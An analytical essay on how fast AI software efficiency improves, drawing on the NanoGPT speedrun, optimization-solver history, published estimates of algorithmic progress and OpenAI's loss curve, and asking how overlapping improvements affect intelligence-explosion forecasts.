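Systems work, which changes only how the machine carries out the calculation, also makes up more of the later records. Judging by their descriptions, seven of the 20 records between May and October 2025 are systems work, and they account for about 29% of that stage's gain in doublings. In the stage from 99 to 67.6 seconds, about half of the records are. Such gains have a limit, since code can't make a chip exceed its maximum speed. Developers of large models also already employ engineers to write this kind of code.

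Some gains came from outside the contest. Installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library the program uses, cut the time by 8% in October 2024 and by 2.4% in July 2025. But a change in the timing rules added 3.8 seconds to the January 2025 record, more than most later records saved.

When gains are this small, even a slight miss of the target loss matters. Jordan and colleagues found that the first few records of mid-2025 probably reached an average loss of 3.281 instead of 3.28. By Qiu and colleagues' rule of thumb relating loss to compute, that difference is worth about 0.6% of the training time, while two of the records gained only 0.4%. Jordan and colleagues let the records stand because the miss probably came from a change to the 8-bit settings in the version used as their baseline. If so, the comparisons between those records are fair, but the next record had to bring the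 loss back down to 3.28 before it could show any gain.

### Failed attempts and effort

A list of records omits failed attempts. Karpathy's autoresearch agent needed 700 experiments to find 20 useful changes, and the 20 successes alone would be weak evidence about returns to research. If contestants kept improving at a steady pace in 2026 only by trying ten times as many ideas, their returns per idea fell steeply.

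Prime Intellect had agents work on the optimizer version of the speedrun, which is scored in training steps. The agents used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on H200 chips to cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2%. They were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they had few new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving.

In a later comparison, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, 18 AI models worked on the same task in 153 runs. The published percentages imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600. For the three best entries, the results after one day and at the end are:

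| AI model | After one day | Final result | Cut on the first day | Average daily cut after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 (8.7 days) | 8.5% | 1.3% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 (2.9 days) | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 (3.6 days) | 5.0% | 2.4% |

In these runs the researcher stays the same and the time is known, and the gains shrink quickly. But the runs cover only the optimizer, so an agent that runs out of ideas for it can't move on to the architecture or the data. Contestants in the full speedrun can, which may be why their gains held steady for so long.

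### Transfer to larger models

Jordan and colleagues agree that some of the speedrun's methods probably won't work at larger scales, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as the limit on output scores. But they report two tests in which most of the gain survived.

In January 2025 Jordan applied the speedrun's methods to a model with 350 million parameters, almost three times as many as the small model, and set a lower target loss. The training time fell from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, a gain of 11.9x. The small model's gain at that point was 15x, so about 91% of the doublings carried over to the larger model. In the other test, an October 2024 version of the program trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to match GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage. Training cost $233 instead of $576, a gain of 2.5x, when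 the small model's gain was about 3.5x. That is roughly 70% of the doublings, although the two gains were measured with different targets.

Individual methods can still fail to transfer. Doing the model's final step in 8-bit arithmetic was part of a 7.6% gain on the small model, but contestants later removed it from the 350-million-parameter version as part of a new record. Both transfer tests also predate the n-gram hints and almost all of the 1% gains, which contestants tuned very closely to one small model.

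The rules don't let contestants choose better text, although data brought the larger gain in the grid of recipes and corpora. Contestants also can't change how the text is split into tokens. A run in January 2025 used a different tokenizer and finished about 7% faster than the record at the time, but it didn't count as a record.

### A longer record from optimization solvers

The record for optimization solvers covers decades. The goal in a linear program is to find the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of linear constraints. A mixed-integer program also requires some of the quantities to be whole numbers, as when an airline assigns planes to routes. Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, dates the first solution of a linear program by the standard method to 1947. That program had 9 constraints and 77 variables, and solving it took 120 man-days.

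Half a century later the software was still improving quickly. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) reviews earlier comparisons of complete solvers. On 758 mixed-integer problems, the 2002 version of the commercial solver CPLEX was about 12 times as fast as the 1997 version. Tobias Achterberg and Roland Wunderling extended the comparison to 2012 and found a further speedup of 4.71x on 2,928 problems. These results imply gains of about 64% a year in the first period and 17% in the second, but the difference may not reflect a real slowdown, because the two sets of problems differ and a set with more easy problems gives a smaller average speedup.

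The measured speedup depends heavily on the choice of problems. Among those that took the 1997 solver more than 27 hours, the average speedup by 2002 was 528x instead of 12x. Part of this difference is real, since better methods save more on hard problems, much as some AI improvements save more in large training runs. But the selection also inflates the speedup, because a solver's time on a problem depends partly on luck, and the problems on which the old solver was slowest tend to be ones on which it was unlucky.

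For some problems there is no finite speedup to report. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* took the best result from several solvers of around 2001 and compared it with the best from several solvers of 2020. None of the old solvers could finish 149 of the benchmark's mixed-integer problems within 24 hours. If a new solver takes a minute on one of them, the gain is at least 1,440x, and nobody knows how much more. An average that leaves these problems out understates progress, while one that includes them depends on where the researchers stopped the clock. (The modern side also had three mixed-integer solvers to choose from against two, and could use eight processor threads, so not all of its advantage is better algorithms.)

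Achterberg and Wunderling also measured how much the main components of the 2012 solver contributed to its performance. Unlike a comparison of versions, this measurement can include the contributions of components that were already in the 1997 solver. Removing such a component can slow the 2012 solver severely, even though the component contributed nothing to the progress in between. Multiplying the slowdowns from all the components would therefore count methods that existed in 1997 as part of the next fifteen years' progress, in addition to any double counting from interactions.

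## Estimates from the history of AI models

Researchers collect published models, note each one's date, training compute and test score, and calculate how much software must have improved to explain the scores. They use this indirect method because hardly anyone can retrain the leading language model of 2020, let alone retrain it with one component changed, whereas developers of optimization solvers can rerun a 1997 program on a modern machine. Most of the code and data for language models are private, and the training runs cost too much to repeat.

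### Crediting software with what compute leaves over

The basic calculation subtracts the contribution of compute from total progress. Suppose the best score on some test rises by 10 points a year while training compute doubles twice a year, and each doubling of compute adds 2 points. Compute accounts for 4 of the 10 points. The other 6 are equivalent to three more doublings, so software efficiency must have grown 8x a year.

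The answer depends heavily on how many points a doubling of compute adds.

| Points per doubling of compute | Points left for software | Software gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2.5x |
| 2 | 6 | 8x |
| 1 | 8 | 256x |

A lower value raises the estimate because it leaves more points to attribute to software and makes each of those points equivalent to more compute.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated their nine-month doubling time by applying a more elaborate version of this method to image classifiers. They also estimated how much each cause contributed to past improvement. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) summarizes their results as 25% to 70% of the gains from algorithms, 30% to 55% from compute, and 10% to 30% from larger data sets.

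Those shares are Shapley values, a tool from game theory. Researchers calculate them by averaging how much each factor adds across every possible order of adding the factors. With the two overlapping text filters, for example, each filter adds 1 doubling of efficiency if it comes first and 0.32 if it comes second, so each filter's share is 0.66. Shapley values always add up to the true total, here 1.32 doublings, and the shares alone don't show that the filters overlap.

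### Effective parameters and effective data

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss on two old collections of text, one from Wikipedia and one mainly from newspaper articles. Their starting point was the Chinchilla formula for loss,

L = E + p/N^a + q/D^b

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. They then replaced N and D with "effective" parameters and data, which grow exponentially with a model's publication date even if the real N and D stay the same. (They also left out the floor, E, in most versions, because their data couldn't pin it down and it made little difference to the doubling times.)

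Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Effective compute is therefore proportional to effective parameters times effective data, and the two growth rates add. If software doubles effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute doubles every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

In this formula, the two kinds of gain multiply exactly, as long as developers can freely trade off model size against training data. Suppose better software makes each parameter worth two old ones and each token worth three. With the same compute, a developer can then choose any mix of effective parameters and effective data whose product is six times the old one, just as if the compute budget had grown sixfold. Ho and colleagues built this assumption into the formula, so their results aren't evidence for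 it. A lab that had run out of text couldn't make this trade-off freely and would gain less.

The formula makes no such assumption about individual inventions, because it contains a date but no term for the Transformer, the Adam optimizer or any other invention. If two inventions overlapped, models that used both had a somewhat higher loss than they would have had without the overlap, which lowers the fitted growth rate.

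Ho and colleagues' preferred version gives a doubling time of 8.4 months for effective compute, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. They put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000x, or 14.4 doublings. Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in the total. Over ten years, a doubling time of 14 months gives a gain of about 400x, while 5 months gives about 17 million x. Even with progress this fast, they concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to the improvement in performance than algorithms had.

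Ho and colleagues also considered whether software had changed the exponents *a* and *b*, which would make gains depend on scale. Three of the about 90 versions of their model allowed for different kinds of scaling exponents, including exponents that changed over time. They compared the versions by leaving out data points and predicting them from the rest. The version they chose, with constant exponents, explained about 91% of the variance in the held-out results, and the three alternatives explained 88% to 91%. This is only weak evidence for constant exponents.

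Training runs got larger every year, so the data couldn't show whether efficiency improved with time or with the size of the runs. Both explanations predict nearly the same losses under those conditions. They would predict different results on fixed hardware, where only improvement with time would continue. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, most of the 22,000x efficiency gain depends on larger runs.

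### Better labs and bigger runs

Ho and colleagues also assume that software quality depends only on the date, so in their model two labs that publish in the same month have equally good software. Parker Whitfill objected in 2025 that software quality differs between labs, and that this can bias the estimate if a lab's software affects how much compute it uses.

The bias could go either way. If the labs with the best software also train the largest models, a statistical fit will attribute some of the gains from software to compute. It will then overestimate the benefit of doubling compute and underestimate software progress, as in the first row of the table above. If labs with worse software compensate by using more compute, the fit will underestimate the benefit of compute and overestimate software progress.

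*The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's 2026 review of the evidence, reports that by Whitfill's argument the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the 2024 estimate. With a ninth as many doublings, 22,000x would become about 3x. The review, whose author worked on the 2024 estimate, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

However, a total of 3x is hard to reconcile with more direct evidence. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, and calculating that figure doesn't require estimating how much doubling compute improves a model. So although Whitfill's objection is a strong reason to distrust the statistical fit, it is only weak evidence that software barely improved.

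In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They expressed each score in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and modeled it as the sum of four terms: one each for training compute, release period and developer, plus a remainder for the individual model. The developer term allows for differences between labs.

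| Source of the difference | Difference in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Shared progress, early 2023 to late 2024 | 7.5x |
| DeepSeek compared with small developers | 2.3x |
| Microsoft compared with small developers | 60.5x |
| 90th compared with 10th percentile of models, within major developers | 41x |

Terms that add in log-odds multiply when converted to compute factors, so the formula implies that a typical Microsoft model of late 2024 was about 450 times (7.5 × 60.5) as efficient as a typical small developer's model of early 2023. But the formula has no term for interactions, so it holds Microsoft's advantage constant across periods. If shared progress was partly other labs catching up with what Microsoft already did, the two factors would overlap and 450x would be too high.

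These factors also look large relative to the score differences behind them. A tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, so the 7.5x from shared progress corresponds to an increase of about 0.69, enough to raise a score from 30% to 46%. If tenfold compute actually raised the log-odds by 1.0, the same scores would imply 4.9x from shared progress and about 26x for Microsoft. Separate terms for developers address part of Whitfill's problem, but a company may still use its best recipes for its largest training runs.

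Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. The compute behind the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period they studied, far more than any software factor in the table. To measure software's effect, they tracked the least compute a model needed to reach a fixed score of 15%, adjusted for guessing. Among the major developers, that amount fell 50-fold.

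Part of the gap between 50x and 7.5x is real, since the larger figure includes the advantages of particular developers. But part of it comes from picking winners. The 50x compares the first model to reach the score with the smallest one that ever did. When models from the same company differ by 41x for no recorded reason, the most efficient of a hundred models will look much better than the most efficient of ten, even in a field that has stopped improving. (The figure rises to almost 8,000x if small developers are included, which adds several hundred more chances to find an outlier.)

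### Pretraining alone or the whole process

Converted to yearly rates, the main estimates look like this.

| Estimate | Measure of performance | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Classifying images | 2.5x |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text | 2.7x |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | MMLU-Pro | about 3.5x |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | Hard mathematics problems | about 4.4x |
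| Epoch AI, best guess | Capability after all training | 10x |

The first two estimates cover only pretraining. Loss on Wikipedia articles can improve through a better architecture or better training text, but it doesn't capture gains from post-training. The gains from text alone may be large, since Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, got 12.0x from newer data and 3.7x from newer recipes in the grid of recipes and corpora.

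Mertens and colleagues calculate compute with a formula for pretraining, six operations per parameter per training token, but a model's test score also reflects any fine-tuning. The score therefore includes gains from post-training, while the compute figure may leave out the compute used to achieve them, and this makes the software look more efficient. This probably helps explain why their factors are larger for mathematics, where they suggest some developers may have made a special effort.

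Epoch AI's 10x figure is a guess at how much efficiency grows across all training compute, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Estimates for pretraining alone range from about 1.1x to 300x a year, and the essay's own estimate is "several times" a year. The essay has little evidence on post-training because companies rarely publish how much compute they use for it.

One check compares two models trained with the same compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a general knowledge test, and the essay uses the relationship between compute and score among OpenAI's models to estimate an efficiency gain of 2x to 5x a year. The other common method, plotting the least compute that reaches a fixed score against time, can be very inaccurate with only a handful of models and has occasionally produced rates of 30,000x a year.

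Some reports of 10x gains may come from inside AI companies. Davidson guesses that they are based on the usual comparison of successive models, which gives inflated results because training runs are growing.

Distillation can inflate the figures too. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the compute, a gain of more than 30x. But training it required BERT, and the two models together took 103% of BERT's compute. In a data set of published models, DistilBERT counts as a large software gain, but a lab training the world's most capable model can't get that gain because it has no better model to distill.

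Dividing the 10x yearly gain for all of training by the 3x for pretraining gives 3.3x a year for post-training. This is a fair description of what post-training added on top of the same year's pretraining gains. Post-training could have added more or less than that to an old base model, depending on whether better base models make reinforcement learning more useful or leave less room for improvement.

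### Loss at OpenAI since GPT-3.5

Until late 2026, outsiders had to piece these histories together from published papers and guesses about compute. Then OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's own pretraining measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). They measure log-perplexity, or loss, on text that the models had not seen in training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

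METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, analyzed the 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fit two straight lines to the models' loss, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, or 7.1 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart.

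Loss falls roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so a slope seven times as steep means about seven times as many doublings of effective compute a year, not seven times as much improvement in software. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the right exponent for this text, but Qiu and colleagues' rule of thumb is about 0.05. With that exponent and a starting loss of 0.91, and ignoring any floor, a fall of 0.022 a year corresponds to effective compute growing about 1.6x a year, and a fall of 0.156 to about 43x. With an exponent of 0.1, the figures would be 1.3x and 6.6x.

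They also don't know how much of the growth was physical compute. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) wished for the same chart with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, for instance, have similar losses. If GPT-5.5 took a tenth of the compute GPT-4.5 did, OpenAI's pretraining became ten times as efficient between the two models, but if it took the same amount, there was no gain.

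Some critics doubt the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that packs more text into each token makes each token harder to predict, so without a correction, the change would hide some of the progress in the flat years. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that the test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase and that newer models train on more code, so their losses may overstate how much they improved in general.

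Other models provide some evidence against Ord's worry. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix. The three measures correlated strongly, and the choice among them hardly affected the results. But these models come from many companies, and OpenAI may have changed its mix of training data more sharply than those companies did.

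### Capability that loss doesn't capture

OpenAI's products kept improving during the years when its pretraining loss was flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Around then, reasoning models appeared and labs put more effort into reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with almost equal pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and reinforcement learning produced much of that gain.

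The pretraining loss of those two models couldn't have shown that gain, because developers measure pretraining loss on the base model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses this limitation while publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. So an estimate of r based only on pretraining loss would miss most of what OpenAI achieved between 2023 and 2025.

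Ivanov tried to separate the effect of pretraining from that of everything else, using reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A formula with one term for the base model's loss and one for the release date explains 90% of the variance in their capability scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall.

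Reading this as about half from pretraining and half from post-training and other later steps relies on the formula's assumption that a given improvement in loss adds the same number of points whatever post-training follows. A good fit is poor evidence for that assumption, since a formula without an interaction also explained 88% of the variance in the efficiency of the two text filters, which overlap heavily. If a better base model gives reinforcement learning more correct answers to reward, some of the progress can't be attributed to either half alone.

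In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Loss began to fall much faster, but two broad capability indices stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis METR researchers proposed in December, that the gap may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as a long chain of reasoning before an answer. Loss measures only how well a model predicts the next token, while a capability test also depends on how well the model uses thousands of tokens. A large improvement in the base model might therefore bring a smaller improvement in test scores if the model gained less from longer reasoning. METR presented the hypothesis in a research note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

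### Two years of research applied at once

The steeper slope could mean that research itself has sped up, perhaps because AI now does more of it. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post by a LessWrong user, suggests a more mundane explanation and argues that METR should have included it. The bend in the curve coincides with a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also, by most accounts, failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years. On this view, the company fixed its problems, applied the ordinary improvements its researchers had accumulated, and then trained several larger models in quick succession with compute it already had.

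A drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 is plausible without any acceleration in research. Suppose OpenAI's researchers had found improvements at the historical rate of 2.7x a year and the company used none of them for two years. Applying them all would then raise efficiency about 7x, which lowers a loss of 0.91 to about 0.82 if the exponent is assumed to be 0.05. Adding an assumed tenfold increase in physical compute would bring the loss to about 0.73, slightly below the 0.76 of the model that did so well in mathematics.

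If gw is right, the slope of 0.156 a year is a poor guide to the future, like the first months of the NanoGPT speedrun, when contestants had several years of published ideas to use up. The average since GPT-4 would be a better guide. Loss fell by about 0.15 between March 2023 and November 2026, or 0.04 a year, which is roughly double the earlier slope. A backlog runs out, so the curve should flatten again within a few model generations, whereas faster research should keep it steep. Both explanations can be partly true, and gw offers the backlog only as the default explanation.

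A backlog would also make Spud an unusually large test of whether improvements stack. Most labs add improvements as they find them, so each gain is measured on top of the last. A company that combines two years of held-back improvements has done what forecasters imagine when they multiply gains from separate experiments. The fall in loss suggests that the improvements at least didn't cancel one another out, but it doesn't show how close the combined gain came to the product of the individual gains.

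Suppose a lab's software efficiency triples in a year. Its researchers may have found five improvements of 1.25x each that multiplied in full. Or they may have found ten, which would have multiplied to 9.3x but overlapped so much that they gave only about 3x. The scores, dates and compute would be the same in both cases, so no fit to historical data could distinguish them. OpenAI may well know which case is closer for Spud, if its researchers tested the improvements separately before combining them. The published curve shows only the combined result, which also includes the effect of an unknown amount of extra compute.

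## What overlap does to intelligence explosion forecasts

If a lab triples its efficiency, the forecast depends on the size of that gain and on the growth in research effort behind it. It doesn't matter whether the gain came from five improvements that multiplied or ten that overlapped. If efficiency and effort both grow steadily, r, the returns to software research, is the logarithm of the yearly growth factor of efficiency divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort triples each year, because staff at the leading labs and the supply of AI chips have both grown at roughly that rate. Under that assumption, four published estimates of efficiency growth give very different values of r.

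| Efficiency growth per year | Basis of the estimate | r | Efficiency gain when research doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | Epoch AI's best guess for all training, including post-training | 2.1 | 4.3x |
| 3x | Compute needed to predict text equally well, pretraining only (Ho and colleagues) | 1.0 | 2x |
| 2.5x | Pretraining at the frontier, where training runs keep growing (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.83 | 1.8x |
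| 1.5x | Pretraining in small runs (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.37 | 1.3x |

Effort grows 3x a year and these estimates lie on both sides of 3x, so they put r on both sides of 1, the threshold for acceleration. Even rounding matters this close to the threshold. Ho and colleagues' fit implies 2.7x a year, which gives an r of 0.90, but Cunningham and colleagues round it to 3x, which gives an r of 1.

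The growth of research effort is uncertain too. If effort only doubled each year, 2.5x growth in efficiency would give an r of 1.3. But effort may now be growing faster than 3x a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort grows fivefold a year, even the 10x estimate gives an r of only 1.4.

Overlap explains little of the spread in the table. The 2.5x rate is higher than the 1.5x rate because it includes gains that appear only in larger runs, and the 10x rate is higher than the 3x rate mainly because it includes post-training. Measurement error also adds to the spread. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, 3.5x a year for the whole training process, which gives an r of 1.14, about half the r from Epoch AI's guess for the same quantity.

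### The size of the correction

Overlap can still move a forecast across the threshold if the forecaster multiplied separate gains. In the grid of recipes and corpora, multiplying the separate gains gives 1.87x a year and an r of 0.57, while the measured joint rate of 1.57x gives an r of 0.41. For gains that overlap this much, the same correction would lower an r of 1.4 to about 1.0. In the experiments that added three improvements to a GPT-2 design, the shortfall was only 4% to 10% of the doublings, and correcting for it would lower an r of 1.4 to about 1.3.

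An r measured on whole systems needs no such correction, and most published forecasts rely mainly on such measurements. Tadepalli's forecast is a good test because one of its estimates does depend on an interaction experiment. The average behind the forecast gives inference efficiency half the weight and three training estimates a sixth each. One of the three is Gundlach and colleagues' figure for improvements that don't depend on scale, 2.6x over eleven years, which includes the 1.33x they measured for several Transformer components together.

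If Gundlach and colleagues had instead multiplied the components' separate gains, they would have got 3.55x. That would raise the scale-independent total from 2.6x to about 7x, but Tadepalli's r only from 1.07 to about 1.09. Leaving out their estimate and dividing its weight between the other two training estimates would raise r to about 1.24. Whether scale-dependent gains count therefore affects this forecast much more than whether the components multiply.

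### Three calibrated forecasts

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew values for six inputs 200,000 times and each time checked whether efficiency and capability both improved fast enough for an intelligence explosion. They did in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges span published evidence that is noisy and mostly historical.

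Median efficiency returns were 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Efficiency alone prevented an explosion in 37% of draws, and capability alone in 7%. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

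Efficiency returns were above 1 in 56% of draws. Because the median is so close to 1, even a modest reduction in efficiency growth would noticeably lower that share. By a rough calculation from Tadepalli's distributions, the share would fall to about 46% if efficiency growth were 10% lower, and to about 30% if growth were 25% lower.

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much each improvement in AI must raise research productivity for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scaling data suggest that the index rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. If r is 1, each point must then raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15%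 more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per point. In early 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI on engineering tasks. By the time models scored 16 points higher, Anthropic's engineers reported a 4x speed-up, which is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think 4x is very likely too high, but they also expect the benefit per point to be increasing.

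The result of this comparison also depends on the choice of r. With the table's r of 2.1, the requirement falls from 15% to about 7% per point, so the estimated 9% is enough. With an r of 0.83, the requirement rises to about 18%.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by Davidson and Houlden forecasts how much AI progress would accelerate once AI has fully automated AI research. They estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. The chances of compressing the same amounts into four months are about 40% and 10%. These years measure total progress at recent rates, half of which came from growing compute, so three years of total progress requires six years of software progress. They consider their approximate range more meaningful than the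 exact numbers. They think progress over one year could easily be more than three times as fast as recently and might be more than ten times as fast, but they don't expect it to be thirty times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

Other forecasters have been more cautious about growth over the next few years. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 METR study in which the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

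### Lower returns, nearer limits and bottlenecks

Overlap could affect these forecasts by lowering r, by bringing the limits of software closer, or by leaving a bottleneck that ends a fast start. The equations from Davidson and Houlden's simulation let us compare the first two. In their median case, research becomes 8x faster at the start, r begins at 1.2, and the limits are 11 years of recent progress away. They assume software has recently doubled every three months, so a year of total progress equals eight doublings of software. Changing one value at a time gives the following results.

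| Change to the median case | Years of AI progress in the first year |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4 |
| r starts at 1.0 | 3.1 |
| r starts at 0.83 | 2.3 |
| r starts at 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Limits 6 years of progress away | 3.4 |
| Limits 16 years of progress away | 5.2 |
| Initial speed-up of 2x | 1.1 |
| Initial speed-up of 32x | 6.7 |

Most of the fast first year comes from the initial jump in research labor. If software progress stayed 8x faster than before, a year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of total progress. So with an r somewhat below 1, progress would still be dramatic that year, but it would slow as the year went on. The 0.83 in the table is Davidson and Houlden's r without any bonus for post-training, which assumes that post-training gains overlap completely with pretraining gains.

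The results from Tadepalli and from Cunningham and colleagues are more sensitive to r, because they concern whether acceleration sustains itself. Their estimates already reflect past overlap, but both calibrations treat the relevant returns as constant, so the estimates would be too high if the remaining improvements overlap more than past ones did. Davidson and Houlden's forecast allows for some of this, because their r falls as software improves.

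Nearer limits would mainly affect how long acceleration lasts. If the limits are less than ten years of progress away, software can't deliver ten years of progress in one year, however high r is. That is already true for 40% of Davidson and Houlden's range, which is uniform from 6 to 16 years. Their 20% forecast already allows for some overlap, because they lowered the top of the range. Further overlap would reduce that forecast more than the 60% forecast, which doesn't need such distant limits. Tadepalli's model has no limit on software, so it can't show how far an explosion would go.

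Bottlenecks can stop acceleration even when the improvements are complements, as in the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Tadepalli's forecast accounts for one bottleneck, the research tasks that only humans can do. Davidson and Houlden assume full automation, which removes that bottleneck.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents quickly run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun, where human contributors' labor costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Agents found their first improvements for less, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. If the same holds for other parts of AI research, adding agents would mostly duplicate work. However, the experiment involved only one program, which was already heavily optimized, and newer agents may find ideas that these agents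 missed.

### Whether research needs more compute for experiments

The more easily labor can replace compute, the less a fixed stock of chips would hold back a growing number of AI researchers. Economists measure this with an elasticity of substitution, which is 0 when research needs labor and compute in fixed proportions and rises as labor becomes easier to substitute for compute.

Suppose labor and compute start with equal weight, and AI raises labor a hundredfold while compute stays the same. At an elasticity of substitution of 0, research effort doesn't rise. At 1, the value Davidson and Houlden assume, it rises tenfold, and at 2.58 about 35-fold.

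Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labor and compute. Counting all research compute, they got 2.58. When they measured compute in experiments at the scale of the largest models, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The two estimates imply opposite forecasts. If useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, additional AI researchers would soon lack the compute to test their ideas. If small experiments are good enough, scarce compute would slow them only moderately.

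Tadepalli names the model's omission of experimental compute as a major limitation. One alternative estimate of research input includes this compute, and it grows faster than labor alone because experimental compute has grown quickly. Using that estimate in the denominator lowers efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80. This adjusts the historical estimate of r but doesn't model a lab whose compute has stopped growing.

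### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, is the most detailed outside evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

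Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR's overall estimate is about 2x. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

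The evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic also withheld METR's reasons for crediting AI with the faster pace. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the faster pace came from many small improvements or a few large ones, which matters especially for overlap.

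Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment, calculates how much labor must speed up for the pace of overall progress to double. Capability depends on both software and training compute, so if only software speeds up, it has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Software research needs both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows as before, labor must speed up by the square of the software speedup. Allowing for uncertainty in the software speedup, Cotra estimates that labor must speed up 4x to 9x.

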